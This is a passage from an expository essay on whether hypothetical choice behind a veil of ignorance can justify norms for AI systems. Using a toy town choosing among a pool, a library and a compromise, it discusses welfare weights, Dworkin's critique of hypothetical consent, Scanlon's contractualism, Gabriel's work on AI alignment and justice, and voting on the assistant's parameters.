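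| What the town tells the assistant | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Ana and Ben count, r = 1, add utilities | Q |
| Ana and Ben count, r = 2, add utilities | R |
| Ana and Ben count, r = 2, add square roots | Q |
| All residents count, 900 like Ana and 100 like Ben, r = 1, add utilities | P |

If the town leaves out r, the assistant will still produce a recommendation, so the town may not notice the omission. The town can find out what the assistant assumed by asking it Hammond's question in several wordings and languages. If the assistant would accept 15 points for Ben in place of 30 for Ana in one version but asks for 40 in another, its r has changed from 2 to 0.75, and the option with the largest sum has changed from the library to the compromise. The assistant then has no stable comparison of the two neighbours, and its recommendation depends on the wording of the request.

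The assistant could instead admit that it doesn't know r and look for a plan that won't turn out very badly. Suppose the town is confident only that r lies between 0.5 and 2. In Ana's units, the most each plan can fall short of the best one is 0.2 for Q, 1 for P and 0.5 for R. In Ben's units, it is 0.2 for Q, 0.5 for P and 1 for R. The assistant can recommend Q and explain that it doesn't know whose gain is larger, but that Q is never far from the best plan within that range.

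This works only if there is a compromise to recommend. If the town can build only P or R, the same reasoning favours the library when we measure the possible shortfall in Ana's units and the pool when we measure it in Ben's. The assistant would then have to ask somebody for a narrower range, or toss the coin.

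## Whether a hypothetical choice can justify a norm for AI systems

Suppose the town tells its assistant everything it needs to know, including that r = 2, and the assistant recommends the library. Ana asks why she should accept the plan she likes least. The town answers that she would have chosen the library if she hadn't known whether she was Ana or Ben.

The town could mean that the recommendation is impartial, that Ana has a reason to accept it, or that the town has the authority to impose it on her. Each claim needs its own support. A spectator at a football match may judge a foul impartially, and the players may have good reason to agree with her, but she has no authority to send a player off.

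Impartiality is the easiest of the three to defend, because a chooser who doesn't know which neighbour she will be can't favour the library on the ground that she is Ben. But an observer who sets r at 1,000 can be just as impartial. If r = 2 came from developers who read a lot and never swim, the imagined choice wouldn't remove their bias. The town therefore has to defend r separately.

### A contract nobody signed

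In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argues that principles can't be enforced against people merely because they would have chosen them. He grants for the sake of argument that people behind the veil would choose Rawls's principles, but replies that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If Ana had actually agreed to let an arbitrator decide, her agreement would count against her even if she had misjudged her interests. But if she only would have agreed, the town can appeal only to the reasons that would have persuaded her.

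Dworkin gives the example of two poker players who discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player can say, "You would have agreed to this before we started." Dworkin thinks this is only a vivid way of saying that the proposal is fair and that nobody without money at stake would reject it. If the second player could show that the proposal was unfair, the first would have no argument left.

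Another example is closer to Ana's situation. On Monday, a man who doesn't know his painting is valuable would sell it for $100. On Tuesday, he learns its value. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday, even though he would have accepted that price on Monday.

Dworkin explains the example by distinguishing a person's antecedent interest, which is the best bet given what they know, from their actual interest, which depends on how things turn out. With r = 2 and even odds, the library is worth 1 on average to the chooser and the pool 0.5, so the library is in her antecedent interest. But Ana knows who she is, and the pool is in her actual interest because it gives her 1 and the library gives her nothing.

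Hypothetical consent matters in some cases. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding can defend a transfusion on the grounds that he would have agreed to it. Dworkin accepts this defence because the man's own will favoured treatment at the time. An AI agent that opens an absent colleague's email archive could offer a similar defence if it had good evidence that she would agree, given her actual views about privacy. An argument from the veil instead appeals to what Ana would want if she lacked knowledge that she has.

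A defender of the veil can answer that it takes away only knowledge that people shouldn't use when they choose principles. Dworkin replies that if it is plainly unfair for Ana to press for the pool because she swims, we can tell her so without an imaginary chooser. If it isn't plainly unfair, he argues, the veil has changed what is in her interest, and we can't describe it as merely stopping her from being unfair. Dworkin doesn't reject every use of hypothetical reasoning. Clayton (2015), in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*, points out that Rawls and Dworkin both rely on it in their theories of justice.

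### Two replies to Dworkin

Rawls did not claim that an imaginary agreement binds anyone. In a passage that Dworkin quotes, Rawls says we should care about an agreement nobody made because the conditions built into the original position are ones "we do in fact accept", or could come to accept after reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says the argument's moral content lies in the restrictions on what the choosers know.

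On this reading, the original position shows Ana reasons she already has. Suppose she agrees that the town shouldn't favour swimmers just because she is one, that she and Ben matter equally, and that Ben would gain twice as much as she would. The imagined choice shows her what follows from these premises if the town adds up gains. She can still reject a premise, and the one she is most likely to reject is that Ben would gain twice as much (r = 2).

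In *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark 2000), Cynthia Stark argues that a hypothetical choice can be part of what justifies a principle, as well as a way to illustrate the reasons for it. The choice has this role if we hold that principles are just because a fair procedure leads to them, and that no other standard exists. Critics often assume instead that ideal choosers would pick certain principles because those principles are already just, which makes the choosers redundant. Stark's argument works better for a procedure with one result than for welfare weights, since two observers can follow Harsanyi's instructions and arrive at r = 2 and r = 0.5. If whatever the procedure produces is just, then the library and the pool are both just choices.

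Dworkin's objection has less force against Harsanyi, whose observer makes no agreement with anybody. Harsanyi was analysing what it means to judge from a moral point of view. If his analysis is right, it does not matter whether Ana consented. Stark notes that few people think our duty not to harm others depends on our having agreed to it.

Survey respondents often don't judge as Harsanyi's observer does, so Ana still needs a reason to think that people should. If she doubts that morality is a matter of averaging utilities, telling her that an impartial observer would average them only repeats the view she doubts.

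Neither reply gives the town authority to impose the result. Stark separates a reason to follow a principle from a licence to enforce it. If I agree to pay someone $25 to weed my garden, he can demand the money when he's done, but if he weeds it without asking, the fact that I would have agreed doesn't entitle him to demand it. She concludes that hypothetical consent can show that a political principle is justified, but that if consent is to license coercion, it must be actual. Some philosophers think people have a duty to obey just governments whether or not they consented. Stark replies that this duty needs its own argument.

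How much authority an AI system needs therefore depends on what it does. An assistant that recommends the library leaves the decision to the town. A system that turns off the pool's heating or rejects someone's claim for benefits acts on people who may never have agreed to deal with it. If Ana accepts a company's terms to use its assistant, her consent doesn't cover what the assistant does to Ben.

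### What no one could reasonably reject

A self-interested chooser may accept a small risk of disaster for a very likely small gain. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that this choice doesn't justify the disaster to the people who suffer it. He first presented his theory in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, an act is wrong if it violates principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced agreement.

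Suppose an AI system can run the town's benefits office in two ways. The fast setting serves 990 residents well but wrongly cuts off the other ten. The slow setting sends difficult cases to a clerk, which delays everyone a little.

| Setting | Utility of 990 residents | Utility of the other ten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Slow | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

Harsanyi's observer picks the fast setting, and so do the cautious observers who add square roots or square the probability of the better outcome, though by tiny margins. But each of the ten loses 9.8 under the fast setting, while nobody loses more than 0.2 under the slow one. If we compare people's objections one by one, as Scanlon's theory suggests, the ten have by far the strongest objections.

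The town might tell the ten that they had a 99% chance of being served well, but that may not even be true. If the system makes mistakes about people with irregular work histories, those people were always going to be served badly.

A utilitarian can answer that the 990 small losses add up to 198, about twice the 98 that the ten lose in total. She can also ask what makes a rejection reasonable. In *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, Darwall explains that welfare matters in Scanlon's theory because a person could reasonably reject reasoning that gave his well-being no weight. Darwall then considers a philosophical utilitarian who has her own view of which aims are rational. Such a utilitarian might think it reasonable to reject the slow setting, and Scanlon would need an account of reasonableness that shows why she is wrong without assuming his conclusion.

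Scanlon's test doesn't supply r either. If the town builds the pool instead of the compromise, Ben loses 0.6r, and if it builds the compromise instead of the pool, Ana loses 0.4. Ben's objection is stronger when r is above 2/3, which is also when Q has a larger sum than P. With two people, comparing the sizes of their objections requires the same information as adding their gains.

### Finding principles that people can share

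In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asks how to choose principles for AI when people disagree about morality. He argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't convince everyone by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. He therefore considers three ways to select principles fairly.

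One approach Gabriel discusses is to start with what people already agree on, even if they agree for different reasons. His main example is human rights. Rights against violence have wide support but give little guidance on which goals an AI system should pursue. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. He also discusses a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they converge on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but disagree about what those principles mean. Private companies produced the largest share of the guidelines, while Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little representation.

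Gabriel's second route is the veil of ignorance, which in his version hides people's moral beliefs as well as their social position. He expects the choosers to want AI systems that are safe and avoid actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control, and might insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the worst off. Applied globally, this last principle would mean that AI doesn't count as aligned until it benefits the world's poorest people. These predictions are plausible, but they don't give the town a value for r.

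The third route is to combine people's actual views, either by continuously aggregating their preferences or through voting and discussion. Gabriel suggests combining the routes in a process that is fair, inclusive and stable, and that gives detailed guidance.

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some AI systems must be justified to the public. He holds that AI has become part of Rawls's basic structure because it influences decisions about parole, welfare and credit. Such systems can profoundly affect a person's prospects, and many separate decisions can add up to large inequalities. For example, if a credit system labels someone a risk, her loan becomes more expensive, which makes her more likely to default.

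Gabriel therefore holds that a private goal can't justify using AI in these settings. The people responsible must offer reasons that citizens with different moral beliefs can accept, test the system before using it, and explain its performance in non-technical language. A benefits office couldn't defend the fast setting by saying it raises the supplier's profits. If its system counted Ben's gains double, the office would have to tell Ana so and explain why. An imagined choice could help with the explanation, but telling Ana that "the model simulated an impartial observer" would not be enough, because she couldn't examine the comparison behind it.

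Gabriel's more recent work moves further from asking only what a user wants. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling object to two common targets for alignment: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They think both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that the usual justification for them is of the wrong kind. In a January 2025 presentation of the work, Gabriel proposed aligning AI with principles that result from treating people's claims fairly. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin respond to the resource-rational contractualism of Levine and colleagues, which uses bargaining as its ideal, and suggest a version centred on impartial deliberation.

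Treating claims fairly may still require weights. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, which builds on Gabriel's 2020 article, uses Broome's theory of fairness to argue that a procedure should respect claims in proportion to their strength, and recommends some randomness in algorithmic decisions. If the town could build only the pool or the library, and Ben's claim were twice as strong as Ana's, a lottery might give him a 2/3 chance and her a 1/3 chance, but somebody would first have to decide that his claim was twice as strong.

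### Who the chooser might turn out to be

Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being each member of a population, but she can't use those chances to decide who belongs to it. Manski observes that people may disagree about whether the population should include past and future generations and other forms of life.

The answer can change which plan wins. Suppose the town has 900 residents like Ana and 100 like Ben, with r = 1. Forecasts suggest that 80% of future residents will be like Ben, who prefers reading, and 20% will be like Ana. Each will get as much from the buildings as a present resident does. The table shows the average utility of each plan.

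| Future residents included | P | Q | R | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | P |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Q |
| 3,000 | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.625 | R |

Each person's preferences and the value of r are the same in every row. Whether the town gets the pool, the compromise or the library depends on how far ahead the chooser looks.

A harder problem arises when the decision affects how many people will exist, because the veil doesn't determine whether the chooser should assume that she will exist. Suppose one housing plan leads to a population of 1,000 with an average utility of 10, and another leads to 1,500 with an average of 8. A chooser who is certain to exist prefers the smaller population. If she is equally likely to be any of the 1,500 possible people, and never existing counts as 0, her expected utility is 6.67 with the smaller population and 8 with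 the larger one, so she prefers the larger.

Including animals raises the question of comparison again. Suppose an AI system that buys food for the town can switch to cheaper eggs, which would raise the welfare of each of 1,000 residents by 0.1 but lower that of each of 5,000 hens by 0.05. Average welfare rises by 0.1 if only residents count and falls by 0.025 if the hens count equally. The gains and losses cancel out if a unit on the hens' scale counts for 0.4 of a unit on the residents'. We can't ask a hen which lotteries it would accept, so even the scale for a single hen has to be based on something other than stated choices.

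AI systems might also belong to the population if they have welfare, which remains uncertain. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Saad 2024) summarizes a draft by Saad and Adam Bradley, which argues that aligning such systems without mistreating them would be difficult. Developers would have to show, among other things, that they weren't wrongfully making the systems suffer, deceiving them or brainwashing them. A norm chosen with only users in mind would not address these wrongs.

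Even if everybody agreed to include AI systems, they would have to decide what counts as an individual before equal treatment of individuals could guide them. If the town's assistant runs as 9,000 copies alongside 1,000 residents, a chooser who counts each copy has a 90% chance of being a copy. If she counts the assistant once, her chance of being the assistant is about 0.1%.

### Who sets the menu and the veil

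Someone also has to decide which options the chooser has. In the harvesting experiment, participants couldn't pick a guaranteed minimum. A developer who offers residents three ways for an assistant to allocate council housing has already ruled out allocating it without an assistant. Even if the residents choose impartially among the three, their choice may not show that any of them is acceptable.

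Whoever tells the choosers what kind of AI they are regulating can also influence the result. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would choose different principles for a personal assistant, a commercial service and a system integrated with public health care.

The same is true of whoever decides what to hide. With r = 1, a chooser who knows how many swimmers and readers there are picks the pool, while one who knows only that both kinds exist and gives them even odds picks the compromise. Another chooser, behind another veil, could decide which facts to hide, but somebody would have to specify what that chooser knows, so at some point people have to defend the set-up directly.

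### Asking people who know who they are

Actual participation can provide some of what the imagined choice lacks. Gabriel argues that voting on the principles AI systems follow may lead to better decisions, gives each person one vote, and lets more people live under rules they have endorsed. A vote can also show that people have actively adopted a principle, and he thinks this adoption makes the principle binding in a way that a good argument alone would not.

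A vote still doesn't show that everyone consents. If 900 swimmers outvote 100 readers, Ben hasn't agreed to the pool, so the town needs a further argument that people should accept the results of fair votes. A vote also doesn't measure how much people care. If r is 10, the sums for the 1,000 residents are 900 for the pool, 1,140 for the compromise and 1,000 for the library, but the pool wins the vote.

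In a discussion before the vote, Ben can explain that the library is the only quiet place where he can study, which gives Ana evidence about his gain that she couldn't get by imagining a lottery. But confident speakers may have more influence than people who stand to lose more, and future residents and hens can't attend. An imaginary chooser can consider those residents and hens, but only if someone decides to include them.

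Following the law is another way to rely on decisions that people actually made. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) proposes a "law-first" approach to alignment. Where citizens elect their legislators, this approach connects an AI system's norms to real political participation. But it may not help the town choose between the pool and the library if both are legal.

The town could combine a hypothetical choice with a real vote. Residents could first consider what they would want if they could turn out to be anyone affected, including future residents. In the ventilator studies, this exercise made older people more willing to support a rule that disadvantaged them. The residents could then discuss the likely gains, publish the values of r they find defensible, and vote on a range for the assistant to use. They could also vote on a minimum that no later decision may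 take from anyone.

Gabriel discusses a similar proposal, in which people delegate detailed rules but a system's basic goals, its "constitution", need stronger endorsement. In the town, residents would approve the range for r and the minimum, and the assistant would work out the heating schedule.

The two kinds of choice can conflict. After hearing every argument, the swimmers might still vote for the pool, even though most residents had favoured the compromise when asked to imagine being anyone. The council would need authority to override the vote, which it could have if residents had earlier agreed to limits on majority decisions. If it follows the vote, it can tell Ben that the rules gave him an equal say, but not that an impartial chooser would have wanted this result. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present moral views, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices.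 The town should therefore be able to vote again on r, and on who counts, without replacing the assistant.
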